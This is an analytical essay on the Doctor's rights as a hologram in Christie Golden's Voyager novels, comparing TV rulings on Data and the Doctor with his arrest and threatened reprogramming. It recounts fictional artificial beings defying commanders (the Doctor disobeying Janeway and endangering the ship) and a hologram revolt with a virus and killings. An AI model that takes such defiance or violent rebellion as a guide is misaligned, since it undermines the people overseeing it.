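# The Doctor's rights as a hologram in Christie Golden's Star Trek: Voyager novel Homecoming

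## The two novels and the rulings they inherit from television

*Homecoming* and *The Farther Shore* are science-fiction novels by Christie Golden, based on the television series *Star Trek: Voyager*. The series ran from 1995 to 2001 and followed a starship crew's seven-year journey back to Earth from the far side of the galaxy. Golden's story begins where the last episode, "Endgame", leaves off, with the crew's return. The fan encyclopedia entry Memory Alpha's *Homecoming* lists the book as the first Voyager novel set after the series. Pocket Books published it in paperback in June 2003 and *The Farther Shore* in July. The e-books came out a few weeks earlier, on May 12 and June 6, according to the publisher's pages, Simon & Schuster's *Homecoming* and Simon & Schuster's *The Farther Shore*. The two books tell one continuous story, part of which concerns the ship's physician, a hologram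 known only as the Doctor. In Star Trek, a hologram is a computer program that projectors give a visible and solid body. Golden took from television the partly answered question of whether such a being has any rights.

Three months before publication, Golden answered readers' questions in Davenport's (2003) *Christie Golden*, an interview for the fan news site TrekToday. She said that she never treated a book as "just" a Star Trek novel. She paid attention to themes the shows had already addressed, and saw the opportunities they had missed as openings for her own books. When one reader asked whether she worried that a later film might "invalidate" what she had written, she said she was "a bit concerned" but called it one of the risks of tie-in fiction. While *Voyager* was still on the air, she had more than once scrambled to rewrite a book that a new episode was about to contradict. Neither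 Golden nor the readers mentioned hologram rights, but her answer applies to them too, because she had to respect every ruling that television had made about artificial beings and could not stop later screenwriters from ignoring hers.

The story opens after the long Dominion War has worn down the Federation, the union of planets to which Earth belongs. In the synopsis in Bundy's review, *Homecoming & The Farther Shore* (2003), the Federation's fleet, Starfleet, treats the returning crew almost as an afterthought and quickly sends them back to their old lives. Then an illness that Starfleet calls the Xanarian flu begins to turn children and old people into Borg, a collective that seizes other peoples, fits them with machinery and absorbs them into a shared mind. Starfleet quarantines the sick and tries to hide the outbreak. Because it started soon after Voyager came home carrying Borg technology,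 suspicion falls on the crew, and Starfleet locks up two former Borg among them, Seven of Nine and Icheb. Meanwhile, holograms on Earth go on strike, inspired by a book the Doctor wrote, and Starfleet arrests him as well. Kathryn Janeway, who commanded Voyager and is now an admiral, sets out with her remaining officers to free the prisoners and find the source of the infection. The source is inside Starfleet, where Brenna Covington, a director in its intelligence service, hopes to become a Borg Queen.

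### What the Doctor is

The Doctor is an Emergency Medical Hologram, Mark One, the first model. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (Grech, Scerri and Zammit, 2017) describes the program as designed for short-term help in a medical emergency, when the ship's real doctor is unavailable. Voyager's crew switched it on when the ship was stranded and kept it running for seven years because they had no other physician. He began as a brusque piece of equipment confined to rooms with projectors. Later he acquired a mobile emitter, a small device that let him go anywhere, and he developed a social life, a taste for opera and a high opinion of himself.

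Two episodes show how far the Doctor had moved beyond his design and how little protection he had. In "Life Line", which Tor.com's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch* (2021) recaps, he learns that his creator, Lewis Zimmerman, is dying and asks Janeway to transmit him home as data so that he can treat Zimmerman. The plan is his own idea, and it leaves the ship without its doctor for a month and the crew without a chance to send letters to their families.

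In the darker "Latent Image" (1999), aliens shoot two members of the crew, and the Doctor has time to save only one. Their chances are equal, and he picks his friend. Afterwards he cannot stop going over the decision. As Grech and colleagues retell it, Janeway explains that his ethical and cognitive subroutines had locked into a feedback loop, and that she saw no remedy except to erase his memory of the events. He finds out, and the breakdown starts again. This time, according to Tor.com's recap, *Latent Image* (2021), she offers to tell him the whole story. By then she has begun to doubt that she had the right to erase his memory. Janeway, who would later speak for his rights, meant well, but she had altered his mind on her own authority and he had no way to refuse.

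### The android's case

Star Trek had put an artificial officer before a court once before, in "The Measure of a Man", an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* first broadcast on February 13, 1989. Commander Bruce Maddox wants to take apart Data, an android who serves on the starship Enterprise, to learn how to build more like him. Starfleet transfers Data to Maddox's command. Data resigns because he doubts that Maddox can put him back together, and Maddox objects that Data is Starfleet property and so cannot resign.

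The episode contains two rulings, and the first goes against Data. Phillipa Louvois, the local legal officer, declares him property based on a precedent that the fan site TrekCore dates to the twenty-first century. Data's captain, Jean-Luc Picard, demands a full hearing. Louvois has no staff, so Picard must argue for Data, and the ship's first officer, William Riker, who is Data's friend, must argue against him. *The Enterprise Precedent* (2012), by lawyers writing as The Legal Geeks, points out that if Riker had declined, Louvois would have decided for Maddox.

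*Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch* (DeCandido, 2011) describes Riker making his case physically. He has Data bend steel with his hands, removes the android's forearm, and finally reaches for the off switch. He argues that because a man built the hardware and wrote the software, a man may turn it off. Picard responds first with the keepsakes Data packed when he expected to leave the ship, including a picture of a dead crewmate he had loved. He then calls Maddox and asks him to define sentience, the franchise's word for the self-awareness that is supposed to entitle a being to rights. Maddox names intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard establishes the first two without much trouble, and Maddox has no answer on the third. Picard then turns to Maddox's plan to build hundreds of Datas. Guinan, a bartender on the Enterprise, had helped him see that they would be a population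 of slaves. He argues that if there is even a small chance that they are conscious, the court must decide how humanity will treat a whole race.

Louvois then reverses herself in a narrow ruling, which Trekkie Feminist's *The Measure of a Man* quotes. She says she does not know whether Data has a soul, or whether she has one, but he must have "the freedom to explore that question himself". She orders that he "has the freedom to choose". This means he may refuse Maddox's procedure, which he does at once.

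Louvois did not find that Data is conscious, and she set no test that another artificial being could meet. *If a robot is conscious, is it OK to turn it off*, a philosopher's essay on the episode in The Conversation, attributes the outcome to a failure to agree on how much consciousness matters for moral standing. Louvois's own words suggest that she was simply unsure whether Data has an inner life at all. Her ruling settled the case of one android who did not want to be dismantled, and it did not address holograms.

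### The hologram's case

*Voyager* returned to the subject twelve years later in "Author, Author", first broadcast on April 18, 2001. The episode takes place shortly before the ship gets home, when the crew have just gained a few minutes a day of live contact with Earth. The Doctor uses his first call to speak to a publisher, Ardon Broht. The Doctor has written *Photons Be Free*, a holonovel, which is an interactive story that the reader enters and plays.

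The reader plays a medical hologram aboard a ship called the Vortex, whose officers closely resemble Voyager's and treat him as a tool. In the first chapter, according to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, he decides to treat a dying crewman before a slightly injured officer, and the captain settles the matter by killing the crewman. In the last chapter, the crew destroy the hologram by decompiling him. The Doctor's friends are hurt. He tells Janeway that he does not consider himself oppressed and that he wrote the book for the other Mark Ones, physically identical to him, whom Starfleet has retired from medicine and put to menial work. He eventually agrees to disguise the characters better, but Broht releases the draft to thousands of holosuites without waiting for the changes and refuses to recall it, arguing that holograms have no rights under Federation law.

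The crew look for a way to stop him. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* (2019) lists defamation and the leaking of classified information among the legal theories they consider. These may have appealed to the crew because neither requires the Doctor to have any rights. But DeCandido (2021), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch*, explains that a secrecy claim would not repair the crew's reputation. Janeway instead asks for a hearing before a Federation arbitrator on the Doctor's own standing.

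Voyager's security chief, Tuvok, argues for the Doctor, starting from the book. A provision of Federation law called the Twelfth Guarantee protects artists, and defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. Nobody disputes that the Doctor created one, so the dispute is over whether he is a person. Broht says that the Doctor is a program and no more sentient than a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's meals. In a line quoted in *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright* (Busser, 2020), Tuvok answers that he has never met a replicator that could "compose music, or paint landscapes, or perform microsurgery". This is a good reply to the comparison, but it shows only that the Doctor is a far more capable machine, which Broht could accept while still denying that he is sentient.

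Janeway therefore has the crew testify to his individuality. They describe his ambition to take command of the ship in a crisis, the social lessons he gave Seven of Nine, and his journey to his dying creator. The evidence also includes something to his discredit that a machine that only carried out instructions would not have done. He disobeyed Janeway's direct orders and endangered the ship to help a group of escaped holograms. When the arbitrator remarks that this was hardly commendable, Janeway replies, in the dialogue collected by TrekCore, "No, it wasn't. But it was Human."

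The arbitrator's ruling comes in two parts. He accepts that the Doctor displays intelligence, creativity, ambition and "even fallibility", and then asks whether these traits are real or whether the Doctor is "merely programmed to simulate them". He says that he does not know. Someone will have to decide eventually, since the issue of holographic rights will not go away, but for now he is "not prepared to rule" that the law should count the Doctor as a person. He is willing, however, to extend the legal definition of "artist" to include him. The Doctor may control his work, and Broht must recall every copy. (Another page on TrekCore reports the outcome as a finding of breach of contract. The arbitrator's own words rest on the definition of an artist.)

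In a preview of the episode, Robert Picardo, who played the Doctor, told TrekToday that the legal question was whether the Doctor is "an artist by definition, and therefore, an individual". The arbitrator accepted that the Doctor was an artist but did not conclude that he was therefore an individual. He extended a definition that applies to persons to someone he would not call a person.

Louvois let Data choose for himself even though she could not tell whether he had a soul. The arbitrator had much the same doubt about the Doctor, but he withheld personhood until somebody could tell whether the Doctor's traits were real. Nobody at the Doctor's hearing mentions Data's case. DeCandido, who has written Star Trek novels himself, finds this maddening because it was the best precedent Tuvok could have cited. He also concedes that the two cases are not quite alike, since most holograms are not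 sentient and a court would need some way to identify the few that are. Jammer's Reviews defends the arbitrator's caution on similar grounds, arguing that a decision maker in the real world would also decline to settle the rights of all holograms on one author's complaint.

The arbitrator's cautious ruling gives the Doctor rights only over his book. He can stop a publisher from selling an early draft, but the ruling gives him no grounds to stop an engineer who has orders to rewrite or delete his program. Louvois, by contrast, gave Data the right to refuse disassembly but did not address anything he might create. The arbitrator's decision also leaves open whether a hologram under arrest can demand to hear the charge and answer it before a court, as a person in custody normally can. Aboard Voyager this hardly mattered, because Janeway had told the Doctor that he had the same rights as every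 other member of her crew. But her promise protected him only while she was in charge of him, and in *Homecoming* she no longer is.

The ruling does even less for the other Mark Ones. They have the same program that the Doctor started with, but they work as miners and have written no books, so a right reserved for artists doesn't help them. DeCandido thinks the whole premise foolish, since a civilisation with starships would not send medical programs to dig with pickaxes. Golden kept it, along with the episode's closing scene. Four months after the hearing, hundreds of holograms with the Doctor's face are mining dilithium, the crystal that starships need for their engines, on an asteroid. One advises another to ask the operator for a program called *Photons Be Free* the next time he is in the holo-lab, and describes it as "quite provocative".

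## What Starfleet does to the Doctor

Starfleet at first ignores the Doctor and eventually orders most of his mind removed. Nobody in authority ever states his legal status, so readers have to infer it from how people treat him. The fullest account of that treatment is in the long synopses of both novels that a reader posting as Derkanus wrote for Goodreads in May 2024. Bundy confirms the main events.

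### A homecoming without a post

In *Homecoming*, Starfleet holds a welcome dinner in San Francisco. Most of the crew have relatives waiting there, but the Doctor and Seven of Nine have none, so they go together. At the dinner, Admiral Owen Paris promotes Janeway, Harry Kim and a few others. The Doctor moves in with Reginald Barclay, a Starfleet officer who had never given up on bringing Voyager home. A month later he is exasperating Barclay, mainly because no one has asked him for an interview. Barclay suggests that he write a sequel to *Photons Be Free*, largely to keep him quiet. George L. Thomas' *Book Review* of the novel (2026) describes the Doctor as an unexpected celebrity, but *Photons Be Free* seems to be much better known than he is.

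Tom Paris, Voyager's pilot and the admiral's son, notices that the Doctor is lonely and has lost his sense of purpose, so he invites the Doctor to move in and look after his baby daughter. After two weeks of this, the Doctor is bored.

Tuvok gets a teaching job at Starfleet Academy, and former rebels in the crew may return to Starfleet at their old ranks, but nobody seems to have work for the Doctor, the ship's chief medical officer. Starfleet does not claim him as equipment either. It impounds Voyager at once to study the unusual technology on board, but the Doctor, who began as part of the ship's sickbay, leaves wearing a mobile emitter from the twenty-ninth century. For a few weeks he has the freedom of a private citizen, apparently because no one has thought about him.

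### The arrest

The Doctor's trouble starts with a visit from Oliver Baines, the human who organises the holograms' revolt. The Doctor refuses to join a violent uprising but says he will gladly help by peaceful means, and Baines leaves him some literature. When the strike begins, the Doctor is working on his new book, about the leader of a hologram revolution. Three security officers arrive and question him about Baines. They copy the manuscript, delete the original and arrest him for treason. They tell him to put on his emitter and come with them, or they will download him by force.

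Within a few minutes the officers have treated him both as a suspect and as a file. They question him, accuse him of a crime and give him a choice, which would be pointless with a piece of equipment. They then make a threat that they could not carry out against anyone else in the apartment. They also override the one right the law had given him, the control over his own work as an artist that the arbitrator granted in "Author, Author". Investigators might well need a copy of a suspect's manuscript as evidence, but they would not need to destroy his.

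Janeway hurries to the apartment, where a Commander Cagiao tells her a computer virus has made holograms refuse their duties almost everywhere. He says Starfleet has taken the Doctor in for questioning because the Doctor had literature from Baines about holograms ruling over "organics", beings of flesh and blood. She tries to pull rank and learns that Admiral Kenneth Montgomery has forbidden anyone to speak to the prisoner. When she reaches Montgomery, he tells her the Doctor has been switched off.

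Switching the Doctor off makes little sense even on Starfleet's own terms, since he cannot answer questions while he is off. Janeway accepts that he deserves punishment if he is guilty and does not dispute Starfleet's right to hold him, but she insists that she is the person most likely to get the truth out of him. Montgomery gives way, and after talking to the Doctor, Janeway arranges for him to stay switched on in a cell.

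Holding the Doctor in a cell instead of deactivating him improves his standing, because Starfleet at least acknowledges that he is someone who might want to leave. A deactivated hologram has no experiences and cannot complain, receive a visitor or prepare a defence. The nearest human equivalent would be keeping a prisoner unconscious for the jailer's convenience.

### One face among hundreds

Apart from Baines's literature, the evidence against the Doctor is that witnesses reported seeing him at many of the places where the saboteurs got into Starfleet's computers. But they could have seen any Mark One, because Lewis Zimmerman gave the whole model his own features. In "Life Line", as quoted by Memory Alpha, Zimmerman complains that 675 of them are scrubbing conduits on waste barges, "all with my face". He had tried to have them decommissioned, but Starfleet overruled him. Baines works at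 a mine staffed by Mark Ones, so he has access to many holograms that look like the Doctor.

When the Doctor suggests to Janeway that the witnesses saw one of the miners, she reasonably objects that other Mark Ones can exist only where there are projectors, and that he owns the only mobile emitter. He answers that Baines must have invented something similar. *The Farther Shore* confirms this, as Baines turns out to have a portable emitter the size of a suitcase. Baines also sends a hologram disguised as a guard into the prison, where the other guards check it with a tricorder, Starfleet's handheld sensor, and let it through. A sighting of the Doctor therefore proves almost nothing, since a copy could pass both a visual check and a scan.

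The Doctor differs from the other Mark Ones in his memories of seven years that none of them shared. Those memories are also the obvious place to look for an alibi, but in Derkanus's account, Montgomery proposes to remove them and nobody at Starfleet suggests examining them.

### The order to reprogram the Mark Ones

Late in *Homecoming*, a guard reports that hologram revolutionaries have blown up several buildings and killed eight people. Montgomery then orders every Mark One reprogrammed, starting with the Doctor. The procedure would remove all their knowledge and desires except those that concern their assigned duties.

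Montgomery has some reason to be afraid. People have died, much of Earth's computer network is infected, and he can't tell which of hundreds of identical programs might join the revolt. If the Mark Ones are equipment, his order is a safety recall and requires no individual inquiries, but if they are persons, it is a drastic collective punishment without a trial. Starfleet never assigned the Doctor any duties, so it is hard to say what the technicians would leave of his program.

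Jarem Kaz, the physician who examines the prisoners, objects that this is equivalent to a lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the front of the brain and left many patients passive and dulled. Montgomery tells him he will lose his job if he has another outburst, and the meeting moves on to the Borg infection.

Kaz's comparison assumes that the Doctor has a mind to damage, which Starfleet law has never settled. But Montgomery can't easily deny it. If Derkanus's wording follows the novel's, the admiral wants to take away the holograms' *desires*, and he can hardly do that unless they have some. He could reply that "desire" is only shorthand for a setting in a program, as when someone says that a thermostat wants the room warmer, but he doesn't make that argument or any other. At Boundary's Edge (2022), a review site, says that people treat holograms as objects even though they can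 demonstrably become sentient with long use.

The comparison to a lobotomy is too mild in one respect. A lobotomy did not usually erase what the patient knew, but this procedure would erase the Doctor's friendships, his music and everything he learned aboard Voyager. The program would still run and have his face. Someone could in principle store a copy of him beforehand, as the officers did with his manuscript, but Derkanus mentions no such plan.

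### What Janeway had done

Janeway had once done something similar when she erased some of the Doctor's memories in "Latent Image". The crew kept this from him for eighteen months. When he confronted her, she defended the decision and compared him to a replicator in need of repair. She relented only after Seven of Nine, who is partly machine, asked whether Janeway would show the same disregard for her wishes. Janeway then treated him as a patient, leaving him switched on and having someone sit with him for as long as he needed. Two weeks later he was still struggling.

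Theme Ontology's *Latent Image story*, a catalogue of the episode's themes, lists informed consent in medicine alongside AI rights. Consent connects the episode to Montgomery's order, but the two cases otherwise differ a great deal. Janeway blocked the Doctor's memory of one incident to keep him working, and Seven was able to restore it, whereas Montgomery wants to remove nearly everything to make him harmless. The m0vie blog (2017) places "Latent Image" among the *Voyager* stories about how easily an artificial character's sense of self can erode, and the reprogramming would erode the Doctor's almost completely.

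Still, Janeway and Montgomery both assume that a superior may edit the Doctor's mind without asking him. Janeway never had to answer to anyone for the first erasure, and her later change of heart did not create a rule that Montgomery had to follow.

### Traitor or property

The officers who arrest the Doctor for treason treat him as a responsible member of the Federation who could have stayed loyal and chose not to. Only someone who owes a state loyalty can commit treason against it. If a ship's computer leaked secrets, people would conclude that it was faulty or that an enemy had tampered with it. Yet Montgomery then prepares to rewrite the Doctor on his own authority, as he might any machine Starfleet owns, which leaves the Doctor with a citizen's obligations but without any of the protections.

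Starfleet might escape the contradiction if it never formally accused the Doctor, and accounts of the charge vary. Derkanus writes in the first synopsis that the officers arrest him for treason, and in the second, also on Goodreads, that Janeway complains he is being held without charges. George L. Thomas' *Book Review* of *The Farther Shore* describes his arrest on suspicion of inciting the rebellion. These accounts are compatible if the officers named a suspicion but no prosecutor charged him. In that case, no one at Starfleet has had to argue in court that a hologram can commit treason.

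That would put the paperwork in order, but it would not justify the treatment. If the Doctor is a suspect, Starfleet should find out whether he did it before doing anything irreversible to him. There was no reason to accuse him of disloyalty if he is a malfunctioning device. The reprogramming cannot count as a sentence for treason either, because it applies equally to Mark Ones who have done nothing, and it would leave a hologram with no memory of any offence. Montgomery can act on both views of the Doctor only because he never has to defend either in court.

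### The prisoners in the nearby cells

The Doctor's lack of legal personhood probably does not fully explain his treatment, because Seven of Nine and Icheb are mistreated too. Seven was born human and Icheb is a Starfleet cadet, and nobody questions that either is a legal person. Security officers burst into Seven's aunt's home and take Seven away. Icheb's fellow students beat him until Tuvok steps in, and he arrives in the cells bruised. Seven's captors force her into a mind-meld, the Vulcan technique for joining two minds, in a dark room. As former Borg, both depend on regeneration alcoves, machines that do for them roughly what sleep does for other people, and Montgomery refuses to provide any. Kaz has already examined them and concluded that they did not cause the outbreak.

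Earl Green, in theLogBook's 2008 review of *Star Trek: Voyager: Homecoming*, connects all this with the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He thinks the book centers on the seemingly limitless detention of "enemy combatants", a phrase he credits Golden with using only once, and on how their captors treat them. He also sees in the book a future equivalent of the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the government's surveillance and investigation powers. Another Goodreads reader also noticed in 2018 that several of the crew are in prison and "not even charged with a specific crime".

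Green's comparison suits Seven and Icheb better than it suits the Doctor. The United States held human beings as enemy combatants, and the dispute was over what a government may do to its prisoners in an emergency, not whether they had minds. Even if an arbitrator had declared the Doctor a person the year before, Montgomery could still have locked him up without a charge, as he did with Seven and Icheb, whose status was never in doubt.

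Personhood may still have made some difference. Montgomery threatened to fire Kaz for protesting on the Doctor's behalf, but he lets Kaz put Seven and Icheb into stasis, a form of suspended animation, after Kaz warns that they will die without treatment. Montgomery may only have wanted to keep two suspects alive. But he can order the Doctor's mind permanently replaced with a more obedient one as a matter of routine, and no one suggests doing that to Seven, even though someone forces a way into her mind.

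### Data as counsel

At the start of *The Farther Shore*, Janeway asks Picard to let Data petition for the Doctor's rights. Data is a natural choice because he once had to fight for the right to refuse disassembly. A petition could have forced a court to take up the question that the arbitrator in "Author, Author" put off.

Kaz warns Janeway that Starfleet is going to reprogram the Doctor and that Seven and Icheb cannot last much longer without regeneration. Janeway gathers Data and her former officers in her apartment and proposes a rescue. Data is not convinced until she calls Montgomery, who admits that he is prepared to let the two former Borg die and to lobotomise the Doctor even though all three may be innocent. Data's reason for joining would apply to any prisoner, so he does not first have to decide whether the Doctor is conscious.

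Baines has been planning a violent raid of his own and has already replaced many of the prison's staff with holograms. Janeway persuades him to follow her plan instead. She arrives at the prison with Data and two holograms disguised as Tuvok and Chakotay, her former first officer. The holograms change their appearance and take the places of Seven and Icheb, who leave disguised as the two officers. At the Doctor's cell, Data demands to speak with his client alone. He then downloads the Doctor's program into his own memory and carries him out.

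The closest the Doctor comes to having a prisoner's rights is a private conversation with a lawyer, which the law normally grants to persons. It would make a weak precedent, however, because some of the staff were working for Baines, so Data's success in getting the meeting is little evidence of what Starfleet believed it owed the prisoner. Data also used the meeting to end the case. Alejandro, a Goodreads reviewer, explains that there was no time for proper channels, and the hearing that several readers had hoped for never takes place.

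Technically, Data does what the arresting officers had threatened to do, but the Doctor wants to go, and he thanks his friends afterwards. In "Life Line" he had asked Janeway to transmit him across the galaxy as data. His dignity evidently depends on having a say in what happens to him, rather than on having a body that nobody can store. His resemblance to the other Mark Ones also helps him escape. A medical hologram stays behind in custody, and when Montgomery finally realises what has happened and goes to check on it, it destroys itself.

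### How the story leaves him

Aboard Voyager, Data alters the Doctor to look like the current model of medical hologram. The Doctor then works with Kaz and the others to defend against the infection by modifying Borg nanoprobes, which are microscopic machines, to block the Queen's signal for a few hours. Once Montgomery learns that Brenna Covington is behind the outbreak, he joins Janeway and helps to kill Covington.

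Montgomery's change of sides matters for the Doctor's case because it shows that the order to reprogram the Mark Ones was not part of Covington's conspiracy. She had failed to corrupt Montgomery and had planted evidence to get him out of the way. He gave the order as an honest officer who thought he had the authority to do it, and her death does not change that authority. He wanted to remove the holograms' desires while keeping their labour. Covington had privately used the same power on a medical hologram of her own, removing its ethical subroutines so that it would use its surgical skill to help turn her into a Borg Queen. None of these holograms had any legal means of refusing.

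Starfleet drops its case against the crew because they have saved Earth. It offers Seven and the Doctor places in a think tank, and the Doctor sends Chakotay an advance copy of his new book, *Photons, Claim Justice*, having evidently recovered or rewritten what the officers deleted. The job offer suggests that Starfleet now sees him as a colleague, but it depends on gratitude, much as his equality aboard Voyager depended on Janeway's promise, and another admiral could withdraw it. Alejandro points out that the novel never addresses the Doctor's legal status. The other Mark Ones were also under Montgomery's order and, unlike the Doctor, had no famous friends to free them. Derkanus does not mention any decision about them.

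## The hologram strike and its moral argument

Montgomery's order to reprogram the Mark Ones applied to hundreds of holograms who had never served on Voyager, and Oliver Baines began his revolt on their behalf. Their grievance dates from the episode "Life Line", first broadcast on May 10, 2000, in which Starfleet has replaced them with newer models and put them to work on waste barges. The nicknames DeCandido lists in his *Star Trek* recap, such as "Emergency Medical Hothead", suggest that the Mark One's temper had counted against it.

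DeCandido, who thinks the arrangement is impractical, also asks why anyone would give such work to something with a personality, which is close to Baines's complaint. Unlike a pump, a Mark One has a physician's training and considerable pride, so if it has feelings, moving waste must be a daily humiliation.

DeCandido wonders why Starfleet didn't just turn the Mark Ones off, and Zimmerman had wanted much the same thing. Shutting them down would spare Zimmerman the embarrassment of seeing his face on a failed product. But nobody who believes that the Mark Ones are persons could accept this, because it would end their lives to save them from a bad job. They have no say in their work. The Doctor also worked hard aboard Voyager, but he could argue with his captain, take up opera and ask for a month away to treat Zimmerman.

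The complaint extends beyond the Mark Ones. At Boundary's Edge notes that *The Farther Shore* contains "rather grim references" to holograms in "seedier programmes", where people presumably use them for pleasures they would not ask of a human being.

### From the mine to the strike

Baines is a maintenance worker, according to Memory Alpha, and a great admirer of *Photons Be Free*. In Derkanus's synopsis of *Homecoming* on Goodreads, he is the only human at his mine. He therefore works among the holograms he wants to free, which may explain why he is so sure they have minds.

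Baines introduces himself to the Doctor as Dr. Oliver Baines and offers him work with a humanitarian group, which thrills the Doctor. When they meet, Baines admits that he isn't a doctor and that he is planning a rebellion. The Doctor offers only peaceful help, so Baines goes ahead without him. Baines's literature goes well beyond equality, with talk of holograms ruling over organics. If it is wrong for humans to rule holograms because both have minds, it is also wrong for holograms to rule humans.

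The general strike, or HoloStrike, begins while Janeway is eating at a restaurant in South Carolina with her former fiancé, Mark Johnson, and his family. The walls, tables and chairs, all projections, suddenly vanish, and only the holographic staff remain. In a recorded message, Baines announces that sentient holograms everywhere will stop work until their demands are met. Derkanus does not list the demands. Baines created the virus that makes holograms refuse their duties, and the podcast Literary Treks describes the rebellion as "bringing the service industry to its knees".

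One Goodreads reader, Sewingdervish, doubts that Earth could have become so dependent on holograms in the seven years that Voyager was away, but the strike would have no force without that dependence. The strike is the easiest part of the revolt to defend. Withholding work is an old and mostly peaceful way for people without votes or lawyers to press their demands, and it is close to the kind of help the Doctor had offered. It could still have cost lives if medical holograms left patients untreated, but Derkanus mentions no such deaths.

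### The bombings

Explosions follow the strike. Libby Webber, Harry Kim's girlfriend and secretly a Starfleet Intelligence agent, waits for him in vain at the Green Dragon restaurant. The restaurant blows up later that night. While Kaz is examining Janeway in the prison infirmary, she hears a guard report eight deaths. Derkanus does not say whether the Green Dragon was one of the buildings in that report.

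The guard's report is the only evidence against the movement in either of Derkanus's synopses on Goodreads, and nobody confesses. Bundy calls Baines "the leader and instigator" of the uprising but does not mention the bombs. Going by these accounts, the novels never confirm who planted them.

Baines is an obvious suspect in the explosions. The Doctor understood him to be planning violence, and he later prepares an armed raid on the prison. Readers might also suspect Covington, who plants evidence against Montgomery and would benefit if Starfleet were distracted, but nothing in Derkanus's account connects her to the explosions. Even if Baines did order them, only he and whoever helped him would be guilty. Montgomery's reprogramming order also covered any Mark One who had done nothing more than stop digging.

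Janeway has already heard the guard's accusation when she and Baines agree on a joint rescue. She talks Baines out of his raid, which probably saves lives. But Derkanus does not describe her asking him about the eight dead, and her alliance with him looks much worse if he killed them.

### Which holograms are on strike?

Baines calls only for holograms "who have advanced to a level of sentience", in Derkanus's wording, to strike. The restaurant scene illustrates the distinction, since the furniture and the waiters are both made of light but only the waiters are supposed to be on strike.

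An earlier hologram rebel failed to distinguish self-aware holograms from simple tools. "Flesh and Blood", a double-length *Voyager* episode first broadcast on November 29, 2000, concerns the Hirogen, a hunting people who use holograms as prey. According to DeCandido's recap, also titled *Flesh and Blood*, an engineer named Donik makes the holograms self-aware and able to feel pain so that hunting them will be more satisfying. The holograms kill most of the hunters and escape in a ship under the leadership of a hologram called Iden. He sets out to free other holograms, takes three from a passing ship, and blows the ship up, killing its two crew members. The three holograms turn out to be simple work aids with no capacity for self-awareness.

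Baines's wording would exclude such programs, but it gives no way to recognise them. A commenter below DeCandido's recap objects to the idea of "holographic rights", comparing it to "vertebrate rights", because only some holograms, like only some vertebrates, are thinking beings. The commenter adds that the hologram is just the external interface of an artificial intelligence. On this view, a court should examine the program and ignore its projected body, so two holograms with the same face might have quite different claims.

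Programs in Star Trek become self-aware in several ways. DeCandido's examples include Moriarty, the Sherlock Holmes villain, who became self-aware by accident, and the singer Vic Fontaine, whose maker designed him to be. Medical holograms become self-aware partly through their design and partly through experience. At Boundary's Edge says prolonged use is enough. If so, any holographic miners who have been running for years would have a stronger claim to rights, but their owners would also have a reason to wipe them regularly, before they developed far enough to make one. Montgomery's reprogramming would interrupt that development whether or not he intended it to.

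Baines also does not say who should decide. Taaya, a Goodreads reviewer, would have liked a court to settle which holograms qualify as citizens after hearing from the crews who knew the Doctor, Fontaine and Moriarty. But such a court would favour holograms who had spent years among friendly officers, and Baines was the only human at the mine who could speak for the Mark Ones.

A strike could have offered a better test, because each hologram could have decided for itself whether to join. A waiter would have given some evidence of a will of his own if he had understood the demands, considered the danger of deletion, and then decided either to stop work or to go on serving dinner.

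Because of the virus, the strike can't show whether holograms have inner lives. If the virus programs them to refuse work, then only Baines is on strike, and a hologram with no inner life would stop as promptly as one with a rich inner life. The work aids that Iden stole would have stopped too. If the virus only removes a block that had forced holograms to obey, each refusal might be a real decision. Starfleet could have looked for infected holograms that kept working, which would have suggested the second possibility, but Derkanus mentions no such search or hologram. He writes that the virus "makes" them refuse, which fits the first possibility better, although a single verb in a summary is weak evidence.

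The Doctor's reply to Baines is better evidence of an independent mind than anything the strikers do. He listened to Baines's offer of freedom for holograms, agreed with the aim and rejected the method. He had good reason to reject it, because in "Flesh and Blood" he had joined Iden's side and given the rebels Voyager's shield frequencies, then watched Iden become a killer.

### Slaves in a simulation

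Baines tries a different kind of persuasion in *The Farther Shore*. He has to remove prison staff before holograms can take their places. According to Derkanus's synopsis on Goodreads, Baines appears in the home of Lieutenant Vassily Andropov, a security officer, creates a double of him and takes him away. Andropov wakes in a desert with about four dozen other captives. Baines rides in on a horse and tells them that in this simulation they are slaves who will build a pyramid, and mounted holograms begin to whip them.

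Andropov protects a young woman named Allyson. He gives her his water, takes most of the beatings meant for her and promises to take her to dinner when they are free, as the daughter he never had. When she collapses, he begs the guards to help, but one of them drives a spear through her chest. Then the program ends. Baines tells Andropov he may go, and when Andropov attacks him, he discovers that Baines is a hologram. Allyson, also a hologram, gets to her feet and pleads that she is a person too. Andropov realises that he still loves her, and Baines asks for his help.

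Baines reverses the roles so that his captives will judge slavery by experiencing it. If Andropov asked himself why nobody may whip him or work him to death, he would probably answer that he feels pain and has a life of his own to lead. The same reasons would protect a hologram who feels pain and has a life to lead. But Andropov cannot learn whether holograms feel pain or have lives to lead by hauling stones. He learns how terrible slavery is for a human being, which he presumably knew already, and he still needs a reason to think it is terrible for a Mark One.

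Allyson is meant to provide the reason. Andropov judged her as he would any stranger, by what she said and how she behaved, and he never doubted that she was a person. He can't see into human minds either. If her conduct was good enough evidence when he thought she was human, Baines can fairly ask why it isn't once he knows she is a hologram.

One answer is that Andropov has learned more than that Allyson is a hologram. He also knows that Baines staged the scene to win his sympathy. Allyson stood up after dying, so her death was acted, and perhaps her thirst and exhaustion were too. Either a conscious actress or a program that felt nothing could have played the part, and Andropov saw nothing to show which she was. His love for her doesn't show that she was conscious, since people can love a house or a ship. It could also have come from fear, because Baines controlled the water, the whips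 and who was with him, and a frightened man will cling to whoever is beside him.

"Life Line" shows that a person can be attached to one hologram without coming to any belief about holograms in general. Zimmerman has had a holographic assistant, Haley, for nine years, and he once cut short a lecture on Vulcan because her program was failing. Yet when his visitors ask him to repair the Doctor, he tells them in front of her that the Doctor is nobody's friend, just a hologram. Haley is hurt, and because he cares about her, she is able to shame him into helping the Doctor by reminding him of what he did for her.

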